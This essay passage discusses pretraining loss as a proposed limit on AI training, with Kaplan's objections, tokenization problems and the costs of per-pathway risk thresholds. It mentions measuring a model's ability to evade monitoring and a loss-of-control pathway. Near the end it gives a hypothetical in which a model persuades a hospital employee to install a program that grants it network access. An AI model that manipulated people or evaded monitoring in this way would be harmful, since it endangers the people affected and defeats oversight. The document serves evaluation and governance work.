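In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02. At the recent rate, it would take less than seven weeks, which leaves little time to agree on a milestone after entering the window.

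Perplexity also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity in OpenAI's data, although almost three years separated them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected almost none of the progress that reasoning models made in that time.

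Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) is a Chinese news report with details of the reply.

The first drawback of a limit on loss is that it doesn't account for capabilities gained through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored 127.

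Second, developers could game the measure by training a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. Third, a limit on pretraining could increase risk, because it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

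Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Developers could fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters in a shared text, but the models would still differ in their training data.

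Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The second measure tracks the loss-of-control pathway and the third tracks the automated-research pathway, so his version is less uniform than Pachocki's. Pachocki's wording already allows for other measurements, and the two may not disagree much about the final system.

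Loss probably works best as an early filter. Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits on training compute this way, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, to identify models that need closer examination. Loss is better than compute in one respect, because it also reflects more efficient training. But it can't replace a threshold for fraud, because a criminal may need only a cheap model from years ago that crossed no limit.

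### The costs of tailoring

Setting a separate threshold for each pathway takes a lot of work. With four harms and seven steps, a company has to justify 28 choices, and an outsider has to check them all. SaferAI's reviewers had to make 780 judgments to grade twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A small developer may reasonably prefer a simpler and somewhat stricter rule to paying for its own laboratory trial.

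Tailoring also gives companies more chances to choose lenient tests. A company could call delivery the bottleneck for pathogens, note that nobody has a test for it and conclude that its model is safe. It could also choose a baseline that already includes its rivals' models. SaferAI's review found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and that most use phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development.

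Publishing the risk tolerance would make such choices easier to challenge, especially if the company set it before seeing the test results. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Someone other than the developer could also choose the test. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'.

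Giving an evaluator access doesn't by itself let the public check the result. Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information from METR's assessment of its research pace, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment where a second opinion would have been most useful.

Some harms involve more than one domain, and tests designed for each domain can miss them. For example, a model might persuade a hospital employee to install a program that gives it access to the hospital's network. Persuasion experiments on political opinions wouldn't measure this ability, and neither would AISI's first cyber range, where the model started with network access. A model could pass both tests and still be able to carry out the attack. Describing the whole pathway to harm before choosing tests should reduce such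 gaps, provided that specialists in each domain work together.

Separate limits can also add up to more risk than anyone intended. A company that tolerated 500 expected deaths a year from each of ten pathways would accept 5,000 in total, and could raise its allowance by another 500 by dividing one pathway into two. A limit on the total would prevent this, but only for harms measured in the same unit.
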